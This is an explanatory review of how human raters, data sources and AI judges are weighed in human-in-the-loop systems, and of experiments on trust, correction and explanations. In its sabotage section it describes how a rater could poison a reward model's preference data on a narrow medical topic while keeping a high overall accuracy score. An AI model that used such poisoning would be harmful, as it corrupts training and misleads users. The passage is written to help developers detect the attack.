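The simplest way to check workers is to mix in some questions with known answers. *Trustworthy Human Computation* (Kashima, Oyama and colleagues, 2022), a survey of systems that pass tasks to large numbers of people, describes this method and one that takes less effort, which is to hire only workers whose past clients approved nearly all their work. Newcomers have no approval rate, though, and the rate may mean little if the new task differs from the old ones. Test questions work for anyone, but somebody has to establish the right answers first.

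### Estimating accuracy without an answer key

*Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) shows how to estimate people's error rates when nobody has the true answers. It deals with errors in patient records, but the method works for any set of items that several people have labelled.

Suppose three employees, Ana, Ben and Cara, vote on whether a message is spam. Ana is right 90% of the time, and Ben and Cara 60%. Ana votes yes and the other two vote no. If spam and genuine mail are equally common and the three make their mistakes independently, then

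$$P(\text{spam} \mid \text{votes}) = \frac{0.9 \times 0.4 \times 0.4}{0.9 \times 0.4 \times 0.4 \;+\; 0.1 \times 0.6 \times 0.6} = \frac{0.144}{0.144 + 0.036} = 0.8$$

The message is probably spam, although the majority said no. Ana's vote multiplies the odds of spam by 9 and each opposing vote divides them by only 1.5, so it would take six people as accurate as Ben to outvote her. A vote from someone who is right half the time doesn't change the odds, but one from someone who is right 10% of the time is as informative as Ana's once the software reverses it.

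This calculation needs the three accuracies, which the software doesn't have at the start. Dawid and Skene's method estimates the accuracies and the labels together:

1. Start with provisional labels, such as the majority vote on each message.
2. Score each person against the provisional labels.
3. Use those scores to recalculate the probability of each label, as above.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

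Scores in later rounds include fractions. The message above counts as 0.8 of a correct answer for Ana and 0.2 each for Ben and Cara.

Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic (2020), in *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings*, give the general form of the model behind these steps. The method looks for the values that make the observed votes most probable, where that probability is

$$P(\text{votes}) = \prod_i \sum_k \pi_k \prod_j \theta_{j,k,y_{ij}}$$

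Here π<sub>k</sub> is the share of items whose true category is *k*, and *y*<sub>ij</sub> is the answer that rater *j* gave to item *i*. The θ term is the probability that rater *j* gives that answer when the true category is *k*. Each rater therefore has a table of error rates instead of one accuracy score, and the model can distinguish an employee who misses spam from one who raises false alarms.

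It may seem circular to grade people against answers that come from the same people. The method works because the rates at which people agree contain information about how accurate they are. Ana and Ben agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens in 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 58% of cases. Ana and Cara also agree 58% of the time, and Ben and Cara 52%. Now suppose that the software has only these three percentages, and that each person is equally accurate on spam and on genuine mail. Let *s* be twice a person's accuracy minus 1, so that a guesser scores 0 and a perfect labeller scores 1. Two people's agreement rate is then half of 1 plus the product of their scores. The products are 0.16 for Ana and Ben, 0.16 for Ana and Cara, and 0.04 for Ben and Cara, so

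$$s_{\text{Ana}}^2 = \frac{0.16 \times 0.16}{0.04} = 0.64$$

Ana's score is either 0.8 or −0.8, so her accuracy is either 0.9 or 0.1. We can't tell which from the votes alone, because they would look the same if all three people were usually wrong and every true label were reversed. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) confirms that three informative labellers are enough in general, as long as their errors are independent and someone decides in advance which way round the labels go.

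Dawid and Skene's procedure can settle on a solution that is not the best one, although they called it "slow but sure". Pullin and colleagues add that it often gives error probabilities of exactly 0 or 1. An employee who happens to make no mistakes on a dozen messages would then count as infallible and could outvote any number of colleagues. Their software avoids this by starting with a weak assumption about every rater, as if each had already given about eight answers with 60% accuracy.

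Developers can also build in stronger assumptions about whom to trust. *VGGSounder* (2025), a dataset for testing models that process sound and video, used Dawid and Skene's method to combine its annotators' votes. It kept the labels of a trusted subset fixed and gave its in-house experts a starting record equivalent to 50 correct answers, so the method treated them as reliable from the first round. This is reasonable if the experts are good, but it means the developers partly decided the experts' credibility in advance.

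### When people agree for the wrong reason

The method depends on people making their mistakes independently. If Cara starts copying Ben's answers, the two of them agree 100% of the time, while Ana still agrees with each of them 58% of the time. The same calculation now puts Ana's accuracy at 0.58, little better than chance, even though she is the best of the three labellers. It also raises Ben's and Cara's accuracy to 1, so the software will repeat every mistake Ben makes.

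This can happen without anyone copying, because people may share a prejudice or misread the same confusing instructions. Users who mark all foreign-language mail as spam would seem very reliable under this method because they agree with one another so often.

Shared errors are a growing problem in language model development, where other language models now supply many of the judgements. Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, point out that these judges often have similar training data, designs and prompts, and so tend to make the same mistakes. They give an example with three judges in which a method that assumes the judges err independently gives the wrong label a probability close to 1, even though it uses each judge's exact error rates.

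They also prove that adding more judges may not help. In one of their cases, each judge votes yes half the time whatever the truth is, but the judges tend to vote together on one kind of item and separately on the other. No number of votes helps a method that treats each judge in isolation, but a method that also uses how often the judges vote together makes almost no mistakes once there are enough judges. Their approach did better than the standard ones on three real tasks (rating relevance, toxicity and summaries) with six language models as judges.

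*JABER* (Yang, Liwang and colleagues, 2026) applies the same concern to the preference ratings that developers use to train language models. Suppose a rater prefers the longer of two answers, and the developer asks other judges whether that choice was right. If they too are biased towards long answers, they will keep approving it. Yang and colleagues prove that a method that assumes the judgements are independent can then become arbitrarily confident in a wrong label.

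Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 70% chance that the choice was right, a 20% chance that it was wrong in a way judges usually notice, and a 10% chance that it was wrong but the judges' bias hides this. Judges approve right choices 90% of the time, noticeable mistakes 20% of the time and hidden mistakes 90% of the time. After ten approvals, a method that treats them as independent puts the chance that the choice was right above 99.9%. The correct figure is about 87.5%, because the approvals almost rule out a noticeable mistake but can't distinguish a right choice from a hidden mistake, which judges approve equally often.

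Yang and colleagues' system therefore tracks both explanations, and it can stop asking for approval and instead request a new label from scratch or send the case to an arbitrator. Where shared bias made repeated checks unreliable, this cut the expected loss, a combined penalty for checks and mistakes, by an average of 4.65% compared with tracking correctness and bias separately. The gain is small, and developers must specify beforehand how common each bias is and how it affects the judges. They therefore cannot include a bias they have not suspected, such as one towards long answers.

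### Deliberate sabotage

A system can easily correct for a saboteur who always gives the wrong answer. Kashima and colleagues describe workers who were asked to tick the normal mail but ticked the junk mail by mistake. Nearly all their answers were wrong, so reversing them gave accurate labels. This works whether the person is malicious or confused. Workers who answer at random to earn money quickly do more damage, because their answers contain no useful information.

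*Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) compared Dawid and Skene's method with majority voting in a simulation where some labellers were adversaries. Dawid and Skene's method recovered the true labels more often, by six to seven percentage points, compared with 3.0 to 3.5 points without the adversaries. But the simulated labellers all voted independently, as the method assumes, so the result is little evidence of how well it handles adversaries who coordinate.

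Saboteurs can also rate accurately most of the time. Suppose only 50 of a developer's million preference ratings concern a certain medical question, and the honest raters prefer the careful answer by 35 to 15. Another 21 ratings for the careless answer would reverse the majority. One person could supply all 21 and still be 97.9% accurate by rating 979 other pairs correctly. Any method that gives each rater a single credibility score would rank this person among the best. A reward model may partly resist the attack by generalising from similar questions. But to detect the attack, the developer has to estimate each rater's credibility separately for each topic, with far fewer ratings for each estimate.

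### When there is no single right answer

Dawid and Skene's model assumes that every item has one true label and that anyone who gives a different one has made a mistake. This is reasonable when raters judge whether an invoice is fake, but less so when they judge whether a chatbot's reply is offensive or which of two answers is more helpful.

In *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*, Kohli (2026) ran the method on two datasets in which people had rated content as safe or unsafe. In one, more than 100 people had rated each item and they often disagreed, yet the method labelled 98% of the items with over 99% confidence. Across the two datasets, it estimated that raters recognised safe content only 50% to 61% of the time, close to guessing, and unsafe content 78% to 83% of the time. Kohli attributes this to the method treating legitimate disagreement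 as incompetence. Kohli also notes that the test used the raters' actual split as the standard, so it shows that the method discards the split, but not that the split was right.

The alternative is to train the model on the split in people's answers. Kohli did this with a task in which people judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. If 62 of 100 people say that it follows, 25 say neither and 13 say that it contradicts, the model learns those shares instead of only the most popular answer. The resulting models predicted the most popular answer about as accurately as ordinary ones (77.8% against 76.9%, not a significant difference). Their uncertainty matched human disagreement much more closely, with a correlation of 0.64 compared with 0.49 for ordinary training.

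About 10 raters per item were enough for most of the improvement in matching the overall shares, but the model needed 20 to 50 to learn which items people dispute. Kohli reports that most datasets in the field have three to five.

Training a model on the split in raters' answers does not remove prejudice. If 60% of raters wrongly consider a dialect rude, the model will learn a 60% probability that it is rude. Asking the same people again after a few weeks would help separate careless answers from settled views, but the settled views could still be prejudiced. Someone, usually the developer, has to decide which disagreements are mistakes to correct and which are differences to preserve.

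### How credible is a data source?

Natarajan and colleagues say that when a person makes the decision, the system typically computes the credibility of data sources rather than of people. The warning about steroids might depend on a blood test, a doctor's old notes and a database of side effects, which can contradict one another.

Several of the same researchers had already proposed a way to measure this. Sidheekh, Tenali and colleagues (2024), in *Credibility-Aware Multi-Modal Fusion Using Probabilistic Circuits*, define a source's credibility as the amount by which the prediction changes when that source is removed. In their system, a separate model makes a prediction *p* from each source, and another model combines these into a prediction about the outcome *Y*. The credibility of source *j* is

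$$C_j = D\big(P(Y \mid \text{all } p)\;\|\;P(Y \mid \text{all } p \text{ except } p_j)\big)$$

where *D* measures how far apart two probability distributions are. The usual choice is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For each possible outcome, it takes the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities, and then averages these using the probabilities from the full prediction. Dividing each source's credibility by the total gives relative scores that add up to 1.

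Suppose the blood test and the notes together give a 90% chance that the patient has diabetes. The notes alone give 60% and the blood test alone gives 85%. Removing the blood test changes the prediction by 0.33 bits and removing the notes changes it by 0.02 bits, so the blood test has about 95% of the relative credibility.

Sidheekh and colleagues combine the sources' predictions with a probabilistic circuit, a network of sums and products that represents how likely every combination of predictions and outcomes is. The circuit can calculate exactly what the prediction would be with any source missing, without retraining. They tested it on a dataset that pairs images of handwritten digits with recordings of spoken ones. When they mixed random noise into one source's predictions and trained the circuit on the result, that source's average relative credibility fell. The circuit recognised 72.2%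 of the digits, about the same as an ordinary neural network (72.4%), which gives no credibility scores.

Despite its name, the measure shows how much a source influences the prediction, not whether the source is true. If the laboratory has swapped two patients' samples, the wrong blood test still scores 95%. If the system has two copies of the same blood test, removing either one changes nothing, so both score zero even though the prediction depends on them. A physician could reasonably use the scores to decide which document to check first, but a high score doesn't justify skipping the check.

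The theorem that Sidheekh and colleagues offer as evidence does not establish that less noisy sources always score higher. It gives a lower limit on a source's expected credibility, and that limit is higher for less noisy sources. But a lower limit cannot rank two sources, and under the theorem's own assumptions this one never rises above zero, the lowest value the measure can take. The noise experiment is better evidence, though it shows only an average tendency.

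A source can also be reliable in only some situations. A camera, for example, is reliable in daylight but not in a dark tunnel. *Context-specific Credibility-aware Multimodal Fusion with Conditional Probabilistic Circuits* (Tenali, Sidheekh and colleagues, 2026) tested this by replacing the images of some digits and the recordings of others with examples of the wrong digit. The earlier method often identified the image as unreliable when the recording was at fault. The new version adjusts the circuit to each case. When every example of the affected digits was corrupted, it got 97.4% right, compared with 70.1% for the earlier method.

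On a second dataset, which pairs photographs of rooms with depth images, the same comparison showed a gain of only about two points. Another variant of the new method rose in accuracy on the rooms from 55.9% to 64.2% as the researchers corrupted more of the test data. They suggest that the noise disrupted an existing preference for one source. They may also have corrupted only certain kinds of room, so that signs of corruption helped identify the room. Real faults seldom provide such clues. Hospital records often have gaps, and the new version needs every source to be present, while the earlier one could work with some missing.

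The group has since tried the method on language models. In *Reliable Fusion of Conflicting Experts* (Tenali, Sidheekh and colleagues, 2026), one model answered multiple-choice questions in three roles, as an expert in medicine, physics and computer science. Weighting the answers by their credibility for each question was 66.5% accurate, the same as averaging them with fixed weights. A variant that used the circuit's prediction directly was less accurate (64.8%), but its confidence matched its accuracy best. Since all three "experts" were the same model, they probably shared many mistakes, which would limit how much any weighting could help.

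### Should the system also judge the person in charge?

Systems that judge people and systems that judge data overlap, because the person in charge is also a source of data. When the physician tells the software that her patient doesn't have diabetes but a blood test suggests otherwise, the software needs some way to weigh her statement against the test. Tenali and colleagues leave combining human and AI experts to future work.

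If the software treated her as just another labeller, she could lose all her authority. Suppose it is right 90% of the time and she is right 80% of the time, with even prior odds and independent errors. When they disagree, the probability that the software is right is 0.18/(0.18 + 0.08), or 69%. This probability is the same in every disagreement, so her answer would never change the outcome. In Chiodo and colleagues' terms, asking her would not be a real query. She would keep some influence only if the software estimated her accuracy case by case and found cases where she was more accurate than it was.

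Such estimates are hard to get. With three labellers, agreement rates show who is more accurate, but two labellers give only one agreement rate for two unknown accuracies. In this example, the physician and the software would agree 74% of the time, and that rate would be the same if she, rather than the software, were right in 90% of cases. The hospital would need a third opinion or a record of what happened to the patients. It would also have to record her judgement before she saw the software's, since automation bias could make her agree with its mistakes.

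Her record on questions of fact, such as whether the patient has diabetes, could help the software estimate her accuracy. But whether pain relief should come first is a judgement about priorities, which has no accuracy to estimate. Software that counted every rejected warning as an error would repeat the mistake of the method that treated disagreement about safety as incompetence.

A hospital can still use an estimate of a physician's reliability without taking the decision away from her. If she often overlooks interactions between drugs, the software could show her more warnings about them. This gives the software more control over what she sees, so she should be able to see and dispute the estimate. If the hospital fears careless or dishonest prescribing, it can require a second physician's signature, which limits her authority through a rule she knows about and another person applies.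 But if the software can discount her order because it rates her unreliable, the hospital has a human-in-the-loop system, even if her name is still on every prescription.

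## How correcting or directing an AI changes people's trust in it

Experiments have found evidence that correcting an AI can either increase or reduce people's trust in it. An employee who spends an afternoon correcting a spam filter might trust it more afterwards because it is learning from her, or less because she has seen its mistakes.

### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

Trust is an attitude. A person who trusts a system expects it to help them reach a goal, although the outcome is uncertain and they have something to lose. Reliance is behaviour, such as following the system's advice. Trustworthiness is a property of the system, namely whether it deserves trust. For *Trust in AI-assisted Decision Making*, Vereschak, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) interviewed seven people who work on AI decision-making systems and seven people affected by such systems, mostly as job applicants. Several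 in the first group made the same distinctions. One said that users may follow an AI's recommendations because they "have no other solutions".

A loan officer whose bank requires her to follow a credit score relies on the score whether or not she trusts it. A physician may trust her software in general and still overrule a warning because she knows something about the patient that the software doesn't account for.

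People's trust in an AI also does not always match how much they rely on it. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.43 between people's stated willingness to rely on an AI and how often they followed its advice, so their statements accounted for about 18% of the variation in their behaviour. *PaperTrail* (2026) tested an interface that shows the evidence for each claim in an AI's answer to a scholarly question. Its 26 participants trusted the AI less than they did with an ordinary interface, by 0.44 standard deviations, but their reliance on it did not change significantly. A sample this small could easily miss a modest change in reliance.

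Heavy use of a system does not show that it is trustworthy, and *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) repeats a warning from earlier reviews against equating the two. Heavy use also does not show that people rely on the system appropriately, because people who accept every suggestion from a very accurate system are only complying with it (*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, 2026).

### Who has to trust whom

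Natarajan and colleagues argue that the human teacher's credibility is crucial to trust when the AI decides, whereas when a person decides, it is crucial that the system is transparent and that people can interpret and explain what it does.

Credibility concerns how much weight the software should give a person's input, while transparency helps a person decide how much to trust the software. Both questions can arise in either kind of system. The physician's software may also have to assess how reliable her statements are, and people who correct a recommender form an opinion of it. Natarajan and colleagues do not discuss how correcting a system affects that opinion.

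They also suggest that a person in charge is unlikely to trust a system that contradicts their expectations, so confirmation bias may affect which systems people trust. This is plausible, but they did not test it, and suspicion of a surprising answer is not always a bias. A physician who is usually right has good reason to want more evidence from software that disagrees with her. She would be biased if she checked the warnings she disliked but accepted outputs that supported her prescription without checking them.

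Natarajan and colleagues are less consistent about where bias comes from. They first attribute it mainly to the human expert and the data in human-in-the-loop systems, and mainly to the algorithm and model, which reflect biased data, in AI-in-the-loop systems. But their closing discussion mentions people's interpretation as a source of bias only for AI-in-the-loop systems, which almost reverses their earlier account.

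Data can bias either kind of system, but people's own biases enter at different points. A prejudiced person who labels training data can affect every later decision the model makes, while one who interprets the model's output affects the case in front of them. If the software also retrains on the interpreter's decisions, their prejudice can affect later cases too.

### People who corrected a system trusted it less

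Research on human teams gave some reason to expect that correcting a system would increase trust in it. People trust a leader more when the leader considers their input and less when it is ignored. Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2020), in *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust*, similarly predicted that people would trust a system more if it improved after their corrections and less if it did not.

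The researchers recruited online workers and analysed the results of 153. Each person reviewed 90 images, in three rounds of 30, from a system that was supposed to draw a box around every human face. In 18 of the images it had missed a face or put a box around something else. The researchers had in fact drawn the boxes by hand, and nothing the participants did could change them.

In the experiment, some participants had to correct each of the system's mistakes by deleting boxes or drawing new ones. Honeycutt and colleagues told them the system would learn from their corrections, and made them wait 45 seconds between rounds while it supposedly updated. The others only said whether each result was right or wrong, and believed their answers would go to the researchers afterwards. In both groups, the system's accuracy over the three rounds rose from 70% to 90% for some participants, stayed at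 80% for others, and fell from 90% to 70% for the rest.

After each round, participants estimated the system's accuracy. At the end, they rated three statements about trust, such as "The system performs reliably", on a seven-point scale. Those who had corrected the system trusted it less and thought it less accurate. Correcting accounted for about 5% of the variation in trust ratings (generalised eta squared = 0.049), a gap of a little under half a standard deviation, and about 3.5% of the variation in estimated accuracy (0.035).

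Contrary to the prediction, Honeycutt and colleagues found no sign that the loss of trust depended on whether the system improved. Participants who saw accuracy rise noticed the improvement and rated the change much more positively than those who saw it fall, but the rise did not significantly increase their trust.

Honeycutt and colleagues suggest that people remember mistakes better when they have to correct them. Both groups had to notice every error, but only one group had to correct the errors. Confirming a correct result took little time, so that group spent a large part of its effort on the one-fifth of images that the AI got wrong. They may also have resented the extra work.

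The design could not show which part of the experience mattered, because the people who made corrections also believed that the system was learning from them. That belief could have raised their expectations and then led to disappointment.

### Later experiments made the result less certain

Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust*, tried to separate these explanations. The first of their three experiments used the same face-detection task, with accuracy fixed at 80%. Some participants corrected the boxes and others only judged them, and half of each group were told that the system was updating. This belief made no significant difference to anything the researchers measured.

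In the other two experiments, a simple classifier labelled passages as coming from a history or a computer science textbook and displayed the five words that had most influenced each label. One group only reviewed the results. Another corrected wrong labels and rated how relevant the words were. A third did the same and also chose and ranked a better list of words. Each passage had a correct label, but people can reasonably disagree about which five words matter most.

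| Experiment | People | Task | Effect of correcting on trust | Effect of correcting on estimated accuracy | Estimated accuracy over the rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 153 | Faces | Lower (0.049) | Lower (0.035) | Depended on the version |
| 2026, first | 107 | Faces | Not significant | Not significant (p = 0.050) | Fell (0.022) |
| 2026, second | 144 | Text | Not significant | Not significant | Rose (0.166) |
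| 2026, third | 94 | Text | Not significant | Not significant | Rose (0.045) |

(The numbers in brackets are effect sizes, except for the p-value. True accuracy was 80% in every round of the 2026 experiments.)

The abstract of the 2026 paper reports that correcting an AI lowered trust and perceived accuracy when there was an objectively right answer. In the new face experiment, the only significant effect of correcting was that people rated the system's change over time more negatively (effect size 0.037), so that experiment alone does not support the claim. Two of its four groups also came from the 2020 data, so it is not an independent replication.

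If the true effect on trust were as large as in 2020, an experiment with 107 people would detect it only about two times in three, so the later experiment doesn't refute the earlier result either. The evidence that correcting reduces trust therefore comes mainly from the 2020 experiment.

Honeycutt and colleagues think that subjectivity explains the difference between faces and text. In their view, people correcting an obvious mistake are repairing a faulty machine, while people choosing better words are bringing it closer to their own way of thinking. This is reasonable, but they did not vary subjectivity directly. The tasks also differed in that the text task gave people reasons for each classification, while the face task only showed boxes around faces.

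The hypothesis also does not easily explain why people thought the text classifier was improving. People who gave no feedback thought so too, so the chance to shape the system cannot have been the cause. The third experiment, which used students and varied the order of the passages, ruled out that the later passages made the classifier look better. Perhaps people got used to the classifier's reasons and began to find them sensible. People wrongly thought that one unchanging system was getting worse and another was getting better, so a user's impression that a system is improving is weak evidence that it is.

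All four experiments have limits that matter for real products. None of the systems learned from the participants, who were online workers or students spending between 11 and 24 minutes on average on a task with little at stake. Those assigned to give corrections had to give them, whereas real users usually correct a system only when they want to. One of the three trust statements, "It is easy to follow what the system does", seems closer to clarity than to trust. The researchers also did not test whether people who trusted the system less would rely on it less.

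### A little control makes people more willing to use an algorithm

Research also suggests that people are more willing to use an algorithm when they can change its output. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) asked people to predict real high-school students' percentile ranks on a mathematics test. Participants saw nine facts about each student and earned more for accurate forecasts. They could use their own forecasts or those of a statistical model, which they knew was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. The researchers varied how much participants could change the model's forecasts if they chose to use it.

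| Permitted changes | Chose the model, study 1 (288 people in all) | Chose the model, study 2 (816 people) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32% | 47% |
| Any change to 10 of the 20 forecasts | 73% | – |
| Up to 10 percentiles on each forecast | 76% | 71% |
| Up to 5 percentiles on each forecast | – | 71% |
| Up to 2 percentiles on each forecast | – | 68% |

The size of the permitted change hardly mattered. Letting people adjust a prediction by two percentiles persuaded almost as many of them to use the algorithm as letting them adjust it by ten, even though its average error was 17.5 percentiles. Dietvorst and colleagues conclude that people wanted some control over the result but did not much care about having more. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025) offers a similar explanation, that adjusting a prediction gives people a tangible sense of control and may make them feel that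 the final decision is theirs.

A third study with 818 people tested whether this effect lasts after people learn how far off the forecasts were. In the first round, the researchers assigned each person a forecasting method. Those who could adjust the model were more satisfied with the process and had more confidence in the model relative to themselves. In the next round, 30% of them chose to use the model unchanged, compared with 12% of those who had not been able to adjust it. However, the people who could not adjust the model had never made their own forecasts, so they had not seen how bad those might be.

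Adjustments did not usually make the forecasts better. In the second round, people who chose the model alone were off by 18.2 percentiles on average, and those who chose to adjust it by up to 10 percentiles were off by 17.9, not a significant difference. People who adjusted it freely were off by 20.3, and those who used only their own forecasts were off by 24.5. Control helped by keeping people from abandoning a model that forecast better than they did.

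People are also more willing to use another person's forecasts when they can make small changes to them. In a supplementary study, being allowed to do so raised the share of people who chose another person's forecasts from 21% to 41%, and the share who chose an algorithm's from 46% to 69%.

### How both results can be true

Honeycutt and colleagues measured what people thought of a system, while Dietvorst and colleagues mostly measured whether people chose to use one. A person can think poorly of a model and still prefer it to their own guesses. But this difference in measures cannot fully explain the different results, because the third forecasting study found that people who could make adjustments also had more confidence in the model.

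A more important difference may be whether the changes helped the person making them. In the forecasting task, people could adjust the forecast that determined their pay, so they had some decision authority, within limits. In the face task, a correction supposedly helped the system do better in the next round, but the person had no use for the corrected picture. If this is what matters, the employee who corrects the spam filter's mistakes is more likely to lose trust than the physician who edits a draft treatment plan for her own patient.

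The two tasks also differ in whether people could see the mistakes. A missed face is obvious, but people cannot see from a forecast that a student will reach the 60th percentile whether it is wrong. The forecasters could therefore adjust the model without looking at its errors one by one. Their result counts against the idea that corrections reduce trust whenever there is an objectively right answer. A student's percentile is as objective as the position of a face, yet the chance to adjust the forecast increased confidence. Visible mistakes do not fully explain the results either, since people in the text task could also see that a passage about a war was not computer science.

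Choice could also matter, because the forecasters could leave any forecast unchanged. No experiment here varied these factors one at a time. Researchers could test them separately by giving everyone the same face-detection system and varying whether people must correct it, whether the corrected pictures count towards their pay, and whether they believe the system is learning.

### Explanations often increase agreement more than judgement

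Natarajan and colleagues want AI systems to be transparent where a person makes the decision. In several recent experiments, however, explanations made people more likely to agree with the system whether it was right or wrong. The usual hope is that seeing a system's reasons will help people notice when those reasons are bad.

Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, asked 240 people whether the prices of used cars were reasonable or too high. An AI gave advice on each car, and the researchers chose the cars so that it was right about 75% of them. When the advice came with explanations, people followed 74.6% of the correct advice, compared with 69.9% without explanations. They rejected 37.7% of the wrong advice, compared with 40.0% without explanations, but this difference was not significant. Explanations made people's decisions about three percentage points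 more accurate, but Mishra and colleagues warn against concluding that they helped people recognise bad advice. Most of the advice was correct, so following more of it was enough to improve accuracy.

Some participants also saw separate verdicts, one based on the car's photographs and one on its specifications. This increased the share of correct advice they followed from 69.8% to 74.7%, but reduced the share of wrong advice they rejected from 41.9% to 35.8%. People treated agreement between the two verdicts as proof that the overall advice was right, although it was no more likely to be right when the verdicts agreed. When the verdicts disagreed, people's decisions did not change.

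Whether such a display helps depends on how often the AI is right. With an AI that was right 75% of the time, the separate verdicts raised accuracy by about two points, a gain that was not statistically significant. If people behaved the same way with an AI that was right only half the time, their accuracy would fall by 0.6 points. Even the group that saw both the verdicts and the explanations was right only 66.9% of the time, while always following the advice would have reached 75%.

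The harm is greater when the person knows something the AI does not. In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (Chen, Gao and Liang, 2025), 752 people acted as hiring managers. In the second half of the experiment, they saw ratings of each candidate's education, experience and personality fit. The AI never saw personality fit, which counted most in the formula that determined the right answer, and the researchers told participants so. Participants made their own decision first, then saw the AI's recommendation and decided again.

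People agreed with the AI in 77.3% of cases when they saw only its recommendation, 81.3% when they also saw a short version of its reasoning, and 81.7% when they saw a long version. Knowing about personality fit improved their accuracy by 18.2 points without the reasoning, 16.2 points with the short version and 15.0 points with the long one. The reasoning therefore led people to make less use of what only they knew, which is often the main reason for putting a person in charge of an AI-in-the-loop system. The reasoning also drew people towards the AI even after they had made up their own minds, which suggests that they do not simply distrust whatever contradicts them.

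Some kinds of information help people tell correct AI answers from incorrect ones. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people difficult factual questions and answers from a fictional language model. Supporting details made people rely more on both correct and incorrect answers. Links to sources made them rely more on correct answers and less on incorrect ones. People were also less likely to accept a wrong answer if its explanation contradicted itself, although only three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers did so.

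A source lets people check an AI's answer, while an explanation of this kind gives them reasons to accept it. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, asked 208 people to assess an AI's verdicts on disputed claims. Participants named the underlying documents as the most useful information, whether the AI was right or wrong, but used them less when they also had an explanation. Those who trusted the AI less tended to use the documents more, and those who trusted it more tended to use its explanations. If this pattern holds elsewhere, people who readily believe a system may be the least likely to check its answers.

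Providing sources may not help people judge an AI's answers. Warren and colleagues mention a question-answering study in which people opened sources only 22% to 28% of the time, and *Signals, Evidence, and Context* cites evidence that citations can increase trust even when they give an answer little support. One of the people Vereschak and colleagues interviewed doubted that busy decision-makers would study explanations, since anyone with time to do so could have made the decision without the AI.

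### What designers can do

Designers should aim for trust that matches how well the system works, which sometimes means reducing people's trust. If an employee corrects a spam filter and learns that it is worse than she thought, it is useful for her to trust it less. But she trusts it too little if she remembers its mistakes so well that she ignores a filter that is usually right. Honeycutt and colleagues mention train operators who distrusted their automatic alarms and switched them off, after which accidents increased.

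If memorable mistakes are the problem, the software could also show people its successes. After an hour of corrections, the employee might see that the filter was right about 96 of 100 randomly chosen messages. The sample has to be random because the messages she chose to correct will make the filter look worse than it is. Honeycutt and colleagues suggest a similar tool, which alerts users when they are spending a disproportionate share of their time on a system's weaknesses. There is no evidence yet that either idea works.

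The forecasting studies suggest letting people change the result in front of them as well as the model's future behaviour. If a correction will not affect the model for weeks, the software should make that clear. Honeycutt and colleagues cite research in which people became frustrated when they could not see what their feedback had changed.

Limiting people's adjustments makes sense only where the model is usually better and the person has no information that the model lacks. Dietvorst and colleagues acknowledge that large adjustments may improve accuracy when people have important extra information. A narrow limit would have stopped the hiring managers from using what they knew about personality fit, and could stop a physician from acting on what her patient has just told her.

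An organisation could also use the forecasting results to win acceptance for a bad model. If being allowed to change a forecast by two percentiles is enough to persuade people to use the model, the organisation can allow that change and nothing more. Participants in the face experiment tended to agree that the system was using their feedback (4.71 on a seven-point scale), although it used none. People may therefore be willing to use a system, or feel in control of it, without having any real control.

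The safest explanations are easy to check and leave out text that merely sounds convincing. Kim and colleagues recommend providing accurate, relevant sources and highlighting contradictions in an answer, but they advise testing both with users first. Mishra and colleagues suggest showing separate verdicts only when they conflict, saying what the conflict means for the system's reliability, and explaining the conflict instead of arguing for each side. In the clinic, the software could tell the physician that the blood test suggests diabetes but the notes do not mention it, and show her the test's date.

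## How to measure a system when a person makes the decision

Accuracy, precision and recall measure only the software's output. They suit a spam filter that works alone, because its output is the decision. When a person decides, the output is only one influence on the decision. A correct warning about diabetes doesn't help the patient if the physician ignores it, and a more accurate model can lead to worse decisions.

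Suppose a hospital tries out two diagnostic models on 100 cases, and a physician makes the final diagnosis each time. Model A is right in 90 cases. Its mistakes look like its correct answers, so the physician accepts everything, and together they are right in 90. Model B is right in 86, but its mistakes are easier to spot. The physician corrects 8 of its 14 mistakes and changes none of its correct answers, so together they are right in 94. If the hospital compared only the models' accuracy, it would choose model A, even though the physician makes more correct diagnoses with model B.

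If *a* is the model's accuracy, *f* the share of its mistakes that the person corrects and *s* the share of its correct answers that the person spoils, then

$$\text{accuracy of the pair} = a + (1-a)f - as$$

Correct answers usually far outnumber mistakes, so wrongly changing a small share of them can cancel the benefit of correcting many mistakes. If the physician also changed 4 of model B's 86 correct answers to wrong ones, model B would lose its advantage over model A. Both *f* and *s* depend on the physician, the display and the time available, so the hospital can only measure them by watching people use the system.

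### Person alone, AI alone and both together

The 94 correct diagnoses do not show that the physician should use model B, because she might have got 96 without it. A person and an AI achieve complementarity if they do better together than either does alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) calls this "human-AI synergy", and uses "human augmentation" for the easier standard of doing better than the person alone. If the physician gets 80 cases right by herself, she and model B achieve both.

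A study therefore has to measure the person alone, the AI alone and the two together on comparable cases. Comparing the joint score with each separate score shows whether the AI improved on the person's decisions and whether the person improved on the AI's. The hospital should also compare the pair with the best AI it could use alone, which may be a different model. If a third model were right in 95 cases, it would make more correct diagnoses alone than the physician and model B make together, even though those two complement each other.

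Records of everyday use are a poor substitute for these comparisons. In 102,059 virtual primary-care visits, clinicians chose a diagnosis from the AI's list 84.2% of the time. The review *AI-Assisted Clinical Decision Support Versus Standard Teleconsultation in Adult Medicine* points out that this figure measures agreement with the AI, not accuracy, because the clinicians could see the AI's output when they chose.

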